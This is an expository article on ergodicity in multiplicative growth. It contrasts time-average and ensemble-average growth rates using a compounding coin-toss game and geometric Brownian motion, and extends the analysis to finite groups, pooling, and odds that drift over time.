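# Non-stationary environments and the gap between time-average and ensemble-average growth rates

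## Growth rates, averages and ergodicity

Invested money and bacterial colonies both grow by multiplication, with each period multiplying whatever the last one left. When chance affects this growth, there are two ways to measure it. One is to average wealth over a very large number of investors, or over all possible futures, and measure how fast that average grows. The other is to follow one investor for a long time and measure how fast their wealth grows. The two growth rates can differ in size and even in sign. Ergodic theory, the branch of mathematics that compares averages over time with averages over possibilities, explains when they agree. For compounding growth, the usual way to make them agree is to take logarithms, but this relies on the odds staying the same from one period to the next. It can fail in a non-stationary environment, where the odds change over time.

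Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, gave what is now the standard example. A player starts with one unit of wealth and stakes their entire wealth on each toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies it by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The multiplier for each round is the growth factor.

### Two rounds of the coin toss

Two rounds can go in four ways, all equally likely.

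| Tosses | Wealth after two rounds | Natural logarithm of that wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| heads, heads | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | +0.811 |
| heads, tails | 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.90 | −0.105 |
| tails, heads | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90 | −0.105 |
| tails, tails | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | −1.022 |
| average of the four | 1.1025 | −0.105 |

Average wealth has risen by 5% a round, since 1.1025 is 1.05 squared, yet only one sequence in four leaves the player richer than at the start. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, a tutorial on software agents that learn from rewards, note this 25% and add that the winning share shrinks exponentially towards zero. The decline is not steady. After three rounds, four sequences in eight are ahead, because two heads and a tail leave 1.35 times the starting wealth. But the player needs heads on more than about 55.7% of tosses to come out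 ahead, and with a fair coin that becomes unlikely over many tosses. The chance is about 14% over 100 rounds and roughly one in 7,000 over 1,000 rounds.

### Two growth rates

Expected wealth is the average wealth across all possible histories, weighted by probability. One toss multiplies it by the average growth factor, (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. The tosses are independent, so after n rounds expected wealth is 1.05 to the power n.

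Growth rates are easier to compare as log growth, the natural logarithm of a growth factor, measured in nats per round. For small values, log growth is close to the percentage change. Expected wealth in the coin toss grows at ln 1.05 = 0.0488 nats per round, or about +4.9%. This is the ensemble-average growth rate, where the ensemble is the imagined collection of all possible histories.

For a single player, wealth after n rounds is a product:

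W(n) = W(0) × r(1) × r(2) × … × r(n),

where r(1), r(2) and so on are the growth factors that actually came up. The law of large numbers, which makes averages of many independent quantities settle down, applies to sums. Taking logarithms turns the product into one:

ln [W(n) / W(0)] = ln r(1) + ln r(2) + … + ln r(n).

This is the whole reason why the logarithm appears; nothing about the player's tastes or feelings comes into it. Each head adds 0.405 to the sum and each tail takes away 0.511. As the rounds mount up, the proportion of heads tends to one half, so the sum divided by n tends to

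½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = ½ ln 0.9 = −0.0527 nats per round.

The corresponding growth factor per toss is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949. Its logarithm is the time-average growth rate, which equals the expected log growth per toss, the average of ln 1.5 and ln 0.6. Peters and Gell-Mann show that a player who keeps compounding will experience this rate with probability one.

After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 131 times the starting stake, while the median player holds about 0.5% of that stake. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) attributes this gap to the skewed distribution of final wealth: almost everyone has next to nothing, and a few players with exponentially growing fortunes raise the average. The average wealth of a finite group grows at 5% per round only for a limited time, because the number of players needed to maintain that rate rises exponentially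 with the number of rounds.

The two averages agree when gains don't compound. Suppose the player always stakes one dollar, gaining 50 cents or losing 40 on each toss. Gains and losses then add rather than multiply, and the average gain is 5 cents a toss, whether taken over many players or over many tosses by one player. Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, draws the same contrast between many games played in parallel, each with its own stake, and games played in sequence, with the proceeds of each staked on the next.

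Fixed stakes and compounding are easy to confuse. Peters and Gell-Mann quote a 1959 textbook on decision theory, by Chernoff and Moses, which advises repeating a game many times if its expected value is favourable, on the grounds that the money is bound to grow eventually. This advice is sound for fixed stakes but ruinous for the compounding coin. Researchers in this tradition call a function of wealth an "ergodicity transformation" if the time average of its changes equals their expected value. The function is wealth itself for fixed stakes and the logarithm of wealth for compounding at constant odds.

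### Why the two rates differ

Jensen's inequality explains the difference. For any random growth factor r,

ln E[r] ≥ E[ln r],

where E stands for the expected value. The logarithm is a concave curve: it rises ever less steeply, so a straight line between two points on it runs below the curve. In the coin toss the two points are at 0.6, where the logarithm is −0.511, and at 1.5, where it is 0.405. Halfway along the line, above 1.05, the height is −0.053. The curve itself stands at 0.049 there. The vertical distance between them, 0.101 nats, is the difference between the two growth rates. It vanishes only when the growth factor does not vary at all.

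The gap between the two growth rates widens with the size of the fluctuations, and in one common model the relation is exact. In *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, Peters (2009) uses geometric Brownian motion, a continuous-time model of investment in which wealth has a constant average growth rate μ and receives random shocks of typical size σ. The ensemble-average growth rate is μ and the time-average growth rate is μ − σ²/2, so volatility lowers the time-average rate without changing expected wealth. One of his examples has μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.45, which are also the mean and standard deviation of the coin's percentage gain per round. The time-average growth rate is then about −0.051, close to the coin's −0.053.

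### Stationary and ergodic

Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm in 1738 as a measure of how useful money is to its owner. In the following century, as *Thermodynamic Formalism in Neuronal Dynamics and Spike Train Statistics* recounts, Ludwig Boltzmann coined the word "ergodic" in his work on the physics of gases. In 1956 John Kelly studied gamblers who maximise the growth rate of reinvested bets. Peters later connected these ideas in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), where the time-average growth rate equals the expected change in Bernoulli's logarithm. Economists dispute whether a rational person ought to maximise that rate.

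A process is a sequence of random quantities, one for each round, and a history is one complete run of it. An observable is a number computed from a history as seen from a given moment, such as the log growth of the current round, or a 1 if the next three tosses are all heads and a 0 otherwise. The lecture notes *Ergodic Properties and Ergodic Limits* define an observable formally as a function f that assigns a number to x, the entire infinite history. If S is the shift that moves the clock forward by one round, the observable's value i rounds later is f applied to x after i shifts.

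A process is stationary if its joint probabilities do not change when all times are shifted by the same amount. In a stationary sequence of coin tosses, heads-heads-tails is as likely in rounds 1 to 3 as in rounds 1,001 to 1,003. This requires the dependence between tosses, as well as the odds of each toss, to stay the same over time.

A stationary process is ergodic if it cannot be split into separate kinds of history. Suppose a dealer picks one of two fair coins at random before play begins and uses it forever. Both multiply wealth by 1.5 on heads, but on tails one multiplies it by 0.6 and the other by 0.7. Before the pick, the odds are the same in every round, so the process is stationary, with an expected log growth of −0.014 nats per round. It is not ergodic, because in the long run half the players lose 0.053 nats a round and the other half gain 0.024, and no player grows at the expected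 rate. Formally, ergodicity requires every event that the shift S leaves unchanged to have probability 0 or 1. Here "the dealer picked the second coin" is such an event, but its probability is 1/2.

G. D. Birkhoff proved the central theorem of the subject in 1931. If a process is stationary and ergodic, and an observable f has a finite expected value, then the average of f along one history converges to that expected value, for every history outside a set of probability zero:

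(1/n) × [f(x) + f(Sx) + f(S²x) + … + f(Sⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f] as n grows without limit.

If the process is stationary but not ergodic, the time average still converges, but its limit depends on which kind of history occurs. The law of large numbers is the special case of the ergodic theorem in which the rounds are independent and all have the same odds.

The meaning of "ergodic" varies between fields. Mathematicians call a process ergodic if it is indivisible, and treat the equality of time and ensemble averages as something to prove. Baumann and colleagues define ergodicity as that equality, while Peters and Gell-Mann call any quantity an "ergodic observable" if its expected value is constant and its time average converges to that value. These usages agree for any observable with a finite expected value in a stationary ergodic process, but can differ outside that setting.

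### Wealth and its log growth

Wealth in the coin toss is not stationary, because its expected value rises by 5% every round. It is therefore not ergodic, and its ensemble and time averages differ. Expected wealth grows without limit, but a single player's wealth shrinks towards zero with probability one, so its average over time also goes to zero. The logarithm of wealth is not stationary either. Its mean falls from −5.3 after 100 rounds to −21 after 400, while its standard deviation rises from 4.6 to 9.2.

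The log growth of each round, by contrast, is 0.405 or −0.511 with equal chance, regardless of the date or earlier rounds. Its joint probabilities don't change over time, so it is stationary. *Ergodicity and Metric Transitivity* shows that every sequence of independent draws from one fixed distribution is ergodic, so log growth is ergodic too. By Birkhoff's theorem, its time average therefore equals its expected value of −0.0527.

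Log growth is the useful observable because it is ergodic and because its sum over the rounds is exactly the change in the logarithm of wealth. Ergodicity alone is not enough, since the growth factor is also stationary and ergodic, yet its arithmetic average over many rounds settles at 1.05 while the player goes broke. That average is correct, but it doesn't measure how wealth grows, because growth factors multiply.

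### Two different gaps

The ensemble-average growth rate, +0.049, is the logarithm of the mean growth factor, and the time-average growth rate, −0.053, is the mean of the factor's logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, the first is never smaller than the second. The gap exists even when the environment is stable, and anyone who knows the odds and payoffs of a single toss can compute it.

Changing odds can open another gap, between the expected log growth at one date and the log growth realised over a history. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but heads has probability 0.6 for the first 1,000 rounds and 0.5 ever after. Each stretch of constant odds is a regime. At the start, expected log growth is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.511 = +0.039 nats. This figure is correct for that round and needs no further correction for Jensen's inequality, because it is already an average of logarithms. But the long-run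 rate along the player's history is −0.053, and a typical player will have lost all the early gains about 740 rounds after the change. If the regimes came in the opposite order, expected log growth would be negative at the start, but the long-run rate would be positive.

In a stationary and ergodic world, this second gap closes as the number of rounds grows, by Birkhoff's theorem. Drift can keep it open, and so can a permanent hidden choice like the dealer's. Writers tend to use "non-ergodic" for all of this. Baumann and colleagues, for instance, list compounding rewards and changing transition probabilities together as causes of "ergodicity-breaking". Separating the two causes matters in practice because taking logarithms deals with compounding but not with a change in the odds.

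An infinite-time average can exist even when probabilities change over time. The two-regime coin has one, and *The Almost-Sure Ergodic Theorem* proves convergence under asymptotic mean stationarity, a condition weaker than stationarity that allows some kinds of drift. *Revisions of the Phenomenological and Statistical Statements of the Second Law*, a work on thermodynamics, calls infinite-time averaging seemingly pointless for time-dependent distributions and suggests local averages instead. This is too strong as a general claim, but the concern has some merit. The coin's limit of −0.053 describes only the second regime, so it does not apply to a player who stops before round 1,000.

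## Finite groups, finite time and the order of limits

Both growth rates of the coin toss are limits. The rate is +0.049 nats per round for infinitely many players after any fixed number of rounds, and −0.053 for a single player after infinitely many rounds. Real groups and histories are finite, so which rate is more accurate depends on how the number of players, N, compares with the number of rounds, T.

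### Two limits that do not commute

Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, worked through this question for the continuous-time model of investment, whose equation is

dx = x (μ dt + σ dW).

Over a short time dt, wealth x changes by a fraction μ dt plus a shock σ dW, where dW is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance dt. The growth rate comes from taking logarithms. For a small fractional change u, ln(1 + u) is close to u − u²/2. In smooth growth the squared term is too small to matter. Here a typical shock has a size proportional to √dt, so its square is proportional to dt, and the squares add up to σ² per unit of time. This gives

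d ln x = (μ − σ²/2) dt + σ dW.

For a player who starts with one unit of wealth, the solution is

x(t) = exp[(μ − σ²/2) t + σW(t)],

where W(t), the sum of all the shocks so far, has mean 0 and standard deviation √t. The growth rate of one history is ln x(t) divided by t, which equals μ − σ²/2 plus σW(t)/t. The random part shrinks like 1/√t, so in the long run the player grows at μ − σ²/2. For expected wealth, the average of exp[σW(t)] is exp(σ²t/2), which exactly cancels the −σ²/2 and leaves exp(μt).

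Now take N independent histories, average their wealth at time t, and compute the growth rate of that average:

g(t, N) = (1/t) ln [(x₁(t) + … + x_N(t)) / N].

If t stays fixed while N grows, the law of large numbers turns the average into expected wealth, and g tends to μ. If N stays fixed while t grows, g tends to μ − σ²/2, whether there are one or a million histories. Peters and Klein prove the second result by noting that an average lies between its smallest and largest members. The highest and lowest of N values of W(t) grow in magnitude only like √t, so their contribution vanishes after dividing by t. The two limits do not commute, and the proof fails if N goes to infinity first, because the highest of infinitely many normal draws is unbounded.

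### When a finite group leaves the expected value behind

A large group therefore ends up with the same growth rate as a single player, only later. How much later depends on the rare histories that supply most of expected wealth. In geometric Brownian motion these are histories in which W(t) is near σt. Larger values of W(t) pay more but are too improbable to contribute much, and smaller ones are common but pay too little. The probability of a history near σt falls roughly as exp(−σ²t/2), so a group of N is likely to contain one only until about

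t_c = 2 ln N / σ².

Peters and Klein found the dependence on ln N but not this coefficient. In their simulations, with μ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.2, the typical group average first differed from expected wealth by a full unit after about 9.5 + 3.9 ln N units of time. The formula with the factor of 2 comes from *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion* (2018). In that paper, Peters and Adamou noticed that a sum over N histories has the same form as a quantity in the random energy model, Bernard Derrida's simplified description of a disordered magnet. Derrida had already found the model's critical temperature, which translates into a critical time for the investors. For 256 histories with σ² = 0.2, it is about 55 units of time. Doubling the group adds only about seven more, whatever its size.

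Peters and Adamou also derive an exact expression for the expected log growth of the group average. At any moment it equals

μ − (σ²/2) × E[s₁² + … + s_N²],

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the members' shares of total wealth. At the start the shares are equal and their squares sum to 1/N, so a large group loses almost nothing to volatility. As time passes, one fortune comes to hold nearly everything, the sum approaches 1, and the whole penalty of σ²/2 returns. The group loses the benefit of its numbers because its wealth becomes concentrated.

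The average growth rate since the start approaches its eventual value of −0.05 gradually. For 256 histories, the long-time approximation borrowed from Derrida's model still puts it at about −0.008 after 1,000 units of time, which is 18 times the crossover time. The approximation is somewhat higher than the median in the simulations, so it probably overstates the delay.

The limits can conflict even when wealth is stationary. In *Geometric Brownian Motion under Stochastic Resetting*, Stojkoski, Sandev and colleagues (2021) reset wealth to its starting value at random times, at an average rate r. The distribution of wealth then settles down, but if r is less than μ, expected wealth keeps growing at μ − r, while the average wealth of any finite group has a long-run growth rate of zero. A large enough group tracks expected wealth indefinitely only if r exceeds 2μ + σ². Stojkoski and colleagues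 call the process non-ergodic because the order of limits matters. By the mathematical definition it is ergodic, since every reset begins a fresh, independent stretch and no player is permanently confined to a separate kind of history.

### The same calculation for the coin toss

Heads contributes half of 1.5, or 0.75, to the expected wealth of 1.05 after one toss, a share of about 71%. The same share applies in every round, so after many rounds most of the expected wealth comes from histories with about 71% heads.

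A fair coin seldom produces such a history. The probability of a proportion q of heads falls roughly as exp(−D × T), with

D = ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

For q = 0.714 this gives D = 0.095. A player with 71% heads gains 0.144 nats per round, and subtracting the 0.095 for rarity leaves 0.049, which is the ensemble-average growth rate. Any other proportion of heads gives a smaller difference. *High-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) treats the general case of this trade-off between size and rarity, and describes quantities whose average depends on exponentially rare cases as not "self-averaging".

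A group needs roughly exp(0.095 T) members to have a fair chance of containing one of these histories.

| Rounds | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Players needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2.65 | 0.35 | 7 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 0.072 | 115 |
| 100 | 131 | 0.005 | 13,000 |
| 200 | 17,300 | 0.00003 | 170 million |

The group sizes are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the exponential leaves out factors that change slowly with T. The exact chance of at least 71 heads in 100 tosses is about one in 62,000. The formula for geometric Brownian motion, with σ = 0.45, gives a similar answer: the average wealth of a group of 13,000 should fall below expected wealth after about 94 rounds. If all eight billion people alive played the game, their average wealth would stay close to expected wealth for only about 240 rounds.

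*Random multiplicative processes* (Redner, 1990), a tutorial for physicists, discusses the contrast between mean and typical values. A Clark University teaching page of the same name, based on the tutorial, uses factors of 2 and 1/2 with equal chances. The most probable product is 1, however many factors there are, but the mean grows by 25% with each factor and reaches about 87 after 20. The page also describes estimating the mean by simulation. A small number of runs produces mostly typical values. As the number of runs increases, a few rare products enter the sample and the estimate fluctuates greatly. It settles near the true mean only after many more runs.

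Young (2009), in *Large deviations*, gives an extreme example in which the factors 0 and 2 are equally likely. The mean product is always 1, but after 20 rounds only one sequence in 1,048,576 has a nonzero product, and that product is 1,048,576.

Peters and Klein report Redner's argument that seeing the expected value for a time τ requires on the order of exp(τ) histories, because the chance of τ successive gains falls exponentially with τ. In their own analysis, small random deviations from the expected value start growing at once, so the group average departs from it earlier than Redner's argument suggests.

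### What pooling does

Averaging the wealth of separate players after the fact does nothing for any of them. Sharing it during the game does. Suppose two players each toss their own coin, put their money together after every round and split it equally. The pair's growth factor is 1.5 if both toss heads, 0.6 if both toss tails, and 1.05 if the coins differ, which happens half the time. The time-average growth rate is

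¼ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 1.05 + ¼ ln 0.6 = −0.002,

or about −0.2% per round. Three players who share in this way have four possible growth factors, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Their rate is +0.0157, or about 1.6%. Peters, in *For to withhold is to perish*, gives the same examples, with the figure for three players as 1.5%. None of the players has become any better at the game, and each coin still loses money for anyone who plays it alone.

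Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, derive the general result for geometric Brownian motion. The average of N independent shocks is smaller than a single shock by a factor of √N, so a pool of N grows at

μ − σ²/(2N).

The exact expression for a group average gives this result if every member's share stays at 1/N. Pooling restores equal shares after each round, which prevents the concentration of wealth that eventually lowers the growth rate of a group of separate players. Adding a second member brings the largest gain, removing half of the volatility penalty, and a third removes another sixth of the original penalty.

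Expected wealth grows at μ with or without sharing, so by that measure a player who has just won the toss would do better to keep the winnings and leave. Peters and Adamou offer the higher time-average growth rate as a reason why cooperation evolves even when sharing creates no new abilities, as when single cells first began to share nutrients. Their basic model assumes that sharing costs nothing, but any cost above about 1.6% of wealth per round would wipe out the three coin players' growth.

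The gain also shrinks as the players' tosses become correlated. If they all depend on the same toss, the pool grows at the same rate as a single player.

### How long a history must be

One history reveals its growth rate slowly. Over T rounds of the coin toss, the measured rate has an average of −0.053 and a standard error, the typical size of its random deviation, of 0.458/√T. The 0.458 is the standard deviation of log growth in a single round. For the rate to stand two standard errors away from zero,

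T = (2 × 0.458 / 0.0527)² ≈ 300 rounds.

In his work on leverage, Peters uses nearly the same parameters and estimates that the time-average growth rate begins to outweigh noise after about 75 units of time. This corresponds to a distance of one standard error, and reaching two standard errors takes four times as long.

Even after 300 rounds, about 2% of players are still ahead, and roughly half have a measured growth rate less than two standard errors from zero. It takes about 1,200 rounds for nearly all players' rates to be at least two standard errors from zero.

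The time needed to detect a growth rate scales with the inverse square of the rate, so small rates are very hard to detect. It takes about 1,100 rounds to detect that the three-player pool is growing, and about 114,000 to detect that the pair, with its rate of −0.2%, is shrinking.

A running average can appear to settle without having reached the right value. Peters and Werner (2017), in *A recipe for irreproducible results*, show this with Brownian motion, the running sum W(t) of random shocks. As a run gets longer, its time average of W(t) changes less and less, which makes it look reliable, but the averages from separate runs spread further apart. Log growth at constant odds doesn't have this problem, but a measurement from a single non-stationary history might.

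All of these waiting times assume constant odds. If the odds change every 100 rounds, a player's estimate of the growth rate has a standard error of 0.046 at the end of each regime, nearly as large as the fair coin's growth rate. Telling a fair coin from one with a 60% chance of heads takes about 200 rounds of each, even for someone who knows when the switch occurred. If the odds change faster than this, the growth rate changes before one player can measure it, and playing longer doesn't help because the later rounds belong to other regimes.

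More players can help if they face the same odds and their outcomes are independent. Ten players produce 300 observations in 30 rounds. They have to average their log growth, though, since the growth of their average wealth would again depend on a few lucky ones.

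## What a time average measures when the odds drift

A player whose odds keep changing can still average log growth over many rounds. The result stays close to the mean of the expected log growths of the rounds played so far. But that mean may never converge, and it may be far from the expected log growth of the next round.

### The strong law for changing odds

Write X(k) for the log growth in round k and g(k) for its expected value. Suppose that the rounds are independent but the odds differ from one to the next. Kolmogorov's strong law of large numbers has one condition, that the sum

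Var X(1)/1² + Var X(2)/2² + Var X(3)/3² + …

is finite. If it is, then with probability one

(1/n) × [X(1) + … + X(n)] − (1/n) × [g(1) + … + g(n)] → 0.

The terms [X(k) − g(k)]/k have mean zero and their variances have a finite sum, so the series of these terms converges with probability one. By Kronecker's lemma, for any sequence of numbers a(k), if the series a(1)/1 + a(2)/2 + a(3)/3 + … converges, then the average of a(1) to a(n) tends to zero. Taking a(k) = X(k) − g(k) completes the proof.

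For the coin with factors 1.5 and 0.6, the variance of log growth is at most 0.21, whatever the chance of heads. The sum in the condition is therefore at most 0.35, and the law holds for every possible schedule of odds. The law can fail when payoffs become more variable over time. If log growth in round k is +√k or −√k with equal chance, its variance is k and the sum diverges. The standard deviation of the average over n rounds then approaches about 0.71 as n grows, instead of approaching zero.

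The odds can also depend on earlier tosses, as when a dealer switches coins after a winning streak. In that case, g(k) is the expected log growth given everything that happened before round k. Each deviation X(k) − g(k) has an expected value of zero given the past, so the deviations form a martingale difference sequence. They may depend on each other but are uncorrelated, so the same proof works because the variance of their sum is still the sum of their variances.

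In *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, Algoet and Cover (1988) compare an investor's actual fortune with a hypothetical one whose log growth in each period equals the log growth expected given the past. They prove that both fortunes have the same long-run growth rate in a stationary ergodic market, under a condition on the size of the returns. If the variance of log growth is bounded, the martingale law of large numbers shows that the gap between the two average growth rates shrinks to zero even without stationarity, though the averages themselves may not converge.

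The agreement is per round, so wealth can still differ enormously. Over 1,000 tosses of the coin, the standard deviation of total log growth can reach 14.5 nats, which is a factor of about two million in wealth.

### Odds that fall from 0.7 to 0.4

Suppose the chance of heads, p, falls in equal steps from 0.7 in round 1 to 0.4 in round 1,000. Expected log growth is 0.916p − 0.511, so it also falls in a straight line, from +0.131 to −0.144. It crosses zero just after round 475, when p is about 0.557. Typical wealth in the table is what a player would have if every round's log growth equalled its expected value, and it is close to the median.

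| Round | Chance of heads | Expected log growth in that round | Mean of the expectations so far | Typical wealth | Expected wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.700 | +0.131 | +0.131 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 250 | 0.625 | +0.062 | +0.096 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 475 | 0.558 | 0.000 | +0.065 | 3 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10³¹ |
| 750 | 0.475 | −0.076 | +0.028 | 9 × 10⁸ | 1 × 10³⁹ |
| 1,000 | 0.400 | −0.144 | −0.007 | 0.001 | 2 × 10³⁸ |

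The typical player loses 38 nats over the last 525 rounds, but an observer who stopped at round 475 and assumed constant odds would predict a gain of 34 nats. A typical history up to then shows average log growth of 0.065 a round with a standard error of 0.020. The average is more than three standard errors above zero and implies that wealth grows by 6 or 7% a round. It accurately describes rounds 1 to 475, but it doesn't predict later growth because the odds drift.

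Checking for drift would not have helped much. Growth averages about 0.098 in the first half of that history and about 0.033 in the second, but the standard error of the difference is 0.041, so many analysts would have attributed the difference to chance. A thousand independent players who pooled their results for round 475 alone would have found average log growth near zero, with a standard error of 0.014. They would have known that growth had stopped, but not that a decline would follow.

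Typical wealth stays above its starting value until about round 950, so nearly the whole history looks like a success measured from the start. By the end, it has fallen to about a thousandth of the starting stake. Because luck still matters a great deal, about 31% of players finish ahead.

Expected wealth, meanwhile, has grown at an average of 0.088 nats per round, compared with −0.007 for the typical player. It keeps rising until about round 851, more than 370 rounds after typical wealth begins to fall. Jensen's inequality accounts for the 0.095-nat gap between the two rates. The falling odds account for the 0.137-nat gap between the first round's expected log growth and the typical player's rate.

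### Drift that averages out

Some kinds of drift leave a well-defined long-run rate. The simplest is a transient that dies out. For example, the chance of heads might start at 0.7, with its excess over one half shrinking by 1% every round. Over an infinite history the excess adds up to 20 extra heads, which raise log wealth by 18.3 nats. Typical wealth ends up about 90 million times what a fair coin would have given, but the long-run rate is still the fair coin's −0.053, because 18.3/n tends to zero. After 1,000 rounds the running mean is still 0.018 above that rate.

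A transient disappears from the average only if its effect on log wealth is finite. Algoet and Cover make this point about markets that are stationary only in the long run, where an investor who goes broke before the market settles can't benefit from what follows. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the investor's average growth rate stays at minus infinity however many good rounds come later.

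Odds can also approach a limit so slowly that their total effect on wealth is unbounded. If the chance of heads in round k is 0.5 + 0.2/√k, the expected number of extra heads grows without limit, reaching about 40 after 10,000 rounds. The running mean of expected log growth still converges to −0.053, because the running mean of any convergent sequence has the same limit as the sequence. The running mean lags, however, and at round 10,000 it is 0.0036 above the limit, while the current expected log growth is 0.0018 above.

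Averages converge even when the odds vary seasonally. Suppose heads has probability 0.6 in odd rounds and 0.5 in even ones. Expected log growth alternates between +0.039 and −0.053, and the long-run rate is their mean, −0.007, which isn't the expected log growth of any round.

### Drift that does not

Alternating regimes become a problem for the time average when they keep getting longer. If each regime is twice as long as the last and the chance of heads alternates between 0.615 and 0.5, expected log growth alternates between +g and −g, where g = 0.0527.

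| Length of regime | Expected log growth per round | Rounds played by its end | Total expected log growth | Running mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | +0.0527 | 1,000 | +53 | +0.0527 |
| 2,000 | −0.0527 | 3,000 | −53 | −0.0176 |
| 4,000 | +0.0527 | 7,000 | +158 | +0.0226 |
| 8,000 | −0.0527 | 15,000 | −263 | −0.0176 |
| 16,000 | +0.0527 | 31,000 | +579 | +0.0187 |

Each regime is slightly longer than all the earlier ones combined, so it always reverses the sign of the running mean, which swings forever between values near +g/3 and −g/3. The strong law still holds, and each player's realised average follows these swings ever more closely, but neither average converges. Typical wealth repeatedly rises above any bound and later falls below any positive fraction of the starting stake.

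If the regimes were of equal length, the swings would shrink and the average would settle at zero. The swings persist when the latest regime remains a fixed share of the history. If each regime is r times as long as the one before it, the running mean eventually swings between plus and minus g × (r − 1)/(r + 1). When each regime is 10% longer than the last, the mean keeps swinging by about 5% of g on either side of zero.

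Averaging can even make matters worse. Suppose the payoffs as well as the luck vary, so that expected log growth starts at a known value and then follows a random walk, changing each round by a random amount of typical size s. After n rounds, the realised average differs from the starting value with a variance of about

v/n + s²n/3,

where v is the variance of log growth around its current expected value. The first term is ordinary noise, which shrinks with more rounds. The second comes from the wandering of the expectation and grows with them. With √v = 0.458, as for the fair coin, and s = 0.001, the standard deviation is 0.046 after 100 rounds and reaches its lowest point, 0.023, at around 800. By 10,000 rounds it has risen to 0.058, and by 100,000 to 0.18. The average is just as poor an estimate of the current expected log growth, because the distance between a random walk's mean and its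 endpoint has the same variance as the distance between its mean and its start. This is the pattern that Peters and Werner found in the time averages of Brownian motion.

With payoffs fixed at 1.5 and 0.6, expected log growth must stay between −0.511 and +0.405, and a random walk that turns back at fixed limits has a long-run average. But that average may take too long to emerge to be useful to the player. If the limits are −0.144 and +0.131 and expected log growth moves by 0.001 each round, the walk takes about 75,000 rounds to spread across the range.

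### A bias drawn once

A dealer could instead choose between a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads and one with a 0.4 chance, each with probability one half, and use the chosen coin for every toss. Before the choice, expected log growth is −0.007 in every round, which matches the mean over the 1,000 rounds of falling odds. Players' realised averages cluster around −0.007 under the falling odds, with a standard deviation of 0.014, but under the hidden bias half of them approach +0.131 and the other half −0.144.

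Like the dealer's choice between two fair coins, this process is stationary but not ergodic. However, the player learns from the tosses. The likelihood shifts towards the coin in use, and after 50 tosses the evidence in a typical history favours that coin by roughly 10,000 to one. The expected log growth given the past tosses therefore moves from −0.007 to one of the two rates. The martingale law relates the player's realised average to the running mean of these updated expectations.

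### Asymptotic mean stationarity

The drifting coins whose averages settle have something in common. Let P(i, B) be the probability that an event B occurs when the observer starts watching after i rounds. In a stationary process it is the same for every i. A process is asymptotically mean stationary if, for every event B, the average

(1/n) × [P(0, B) + P(1, B) + … + P(n − 1, B)]

converges as n grows. The limits form a set of probabilities of their own, the stationary mean, and this is always stationary. Moving the start by one round changes only the first and last terms of the sum, so the average changes by at most 1/n.

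*Characterization of Information Channels for Asymptotic Mean Stationarity and Stochastic Stability* (2012) notes that seasonal processes are asymptotically mean stationary. The stationary mean of the seasonal coin is the same alternation begun at a random point in the cycle. It gives two heads in a row with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, whereas a coin with a constant 0.55 chance of heads would give 0.3025. The doubling regimes are not asymptotically mean stationary, because even the average probability of heads keeps swinging between about 0.538 and 0.577. The unbounded random walk is not either, because its probability spreads over ever larger values and leaves no stationary distribution, and even the fraction of rounds with positive expected log growth never settles.

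The time average of every bounded observable converges with probability one exactly when the process is asymptotically mean stationary. Schönhuth (2008), in *The ergodic decomposition of asymptotically mean stationary random sources*, credits this equivalence to Dowker as well as Gray and Kieffer. According to Schönhuth, Dowker introduced the property in 1952, but it attracted much research only after two information theorists, Gray and Kieffer, published *Asymptotically Mean Stationary Measures* (1980). That paper gave necessary and sufficient conditions for the ergodic theorem to hold.

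One direction has a short proof. Suppose that all such time averages converge, and take the observable that is 1 when B occurs and 0 otherwise. Its time average is the frequency of B, which therefore converges. Since frequencies lie between 0 and 1, their expected values converge too. The expected frequency of B over n rounds is the average in the definition, so that average converges.

The lecture notes *The Almost-Sure Ergodic Theorem* set out the other direction in detail. By Birkhoff's theorem, time averages converge with probability one under the stationary mean. Whether a history's time average converges doesn't depend on any finite number of early rounds, so the shift leaves the event "the average converges" unchanged. The event therefore has the same probability from every starting point, and all the terms in the definition of the stationary mean are equal. The original process must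 then give the event the same probability as the stationary mean does, which is one.

This requirement is stronger than it may seem because it covers every bounded observable. The coin with chances 0.5 + 0.2/√k does not meet it, even though its odds converge. Suppose each head scores +½ and each tail −½. If we divide the score of toss k by √k, add up the first n results and divide the total by ln n, the result tends to 0.2 for the drifting coin and to 0 for a fair one as n grows. Dropping early tosses does not alter the limit, so the shift also leaves the event "the limit is 0.2" unchanged. A process and its stationary mean must give every such event the same probability, but this one has probability one under the drifting coin and zero under the fair coin, which is the only candidate for a stationary mean. With 0.2/k in place of 0.2/√k, the drift fades fast enough for the property to hold.

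*On Stochastic Stability of a Class of non-Markovian Processes* (2016) gives an equivalent criterion, which requires a stationary process such that any event with probability zero under that process becomes improbable in the original process as time passes. The slow coin violates this criterion only through events that involve infinitely many rounds. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) defines asymptotic mean stationarity through the frequencies of events along a single history. For events that involve a fixed, finite number of rounds, which are all that anyone can observe, the slow coin's frequencies converge like those of a fair coin.

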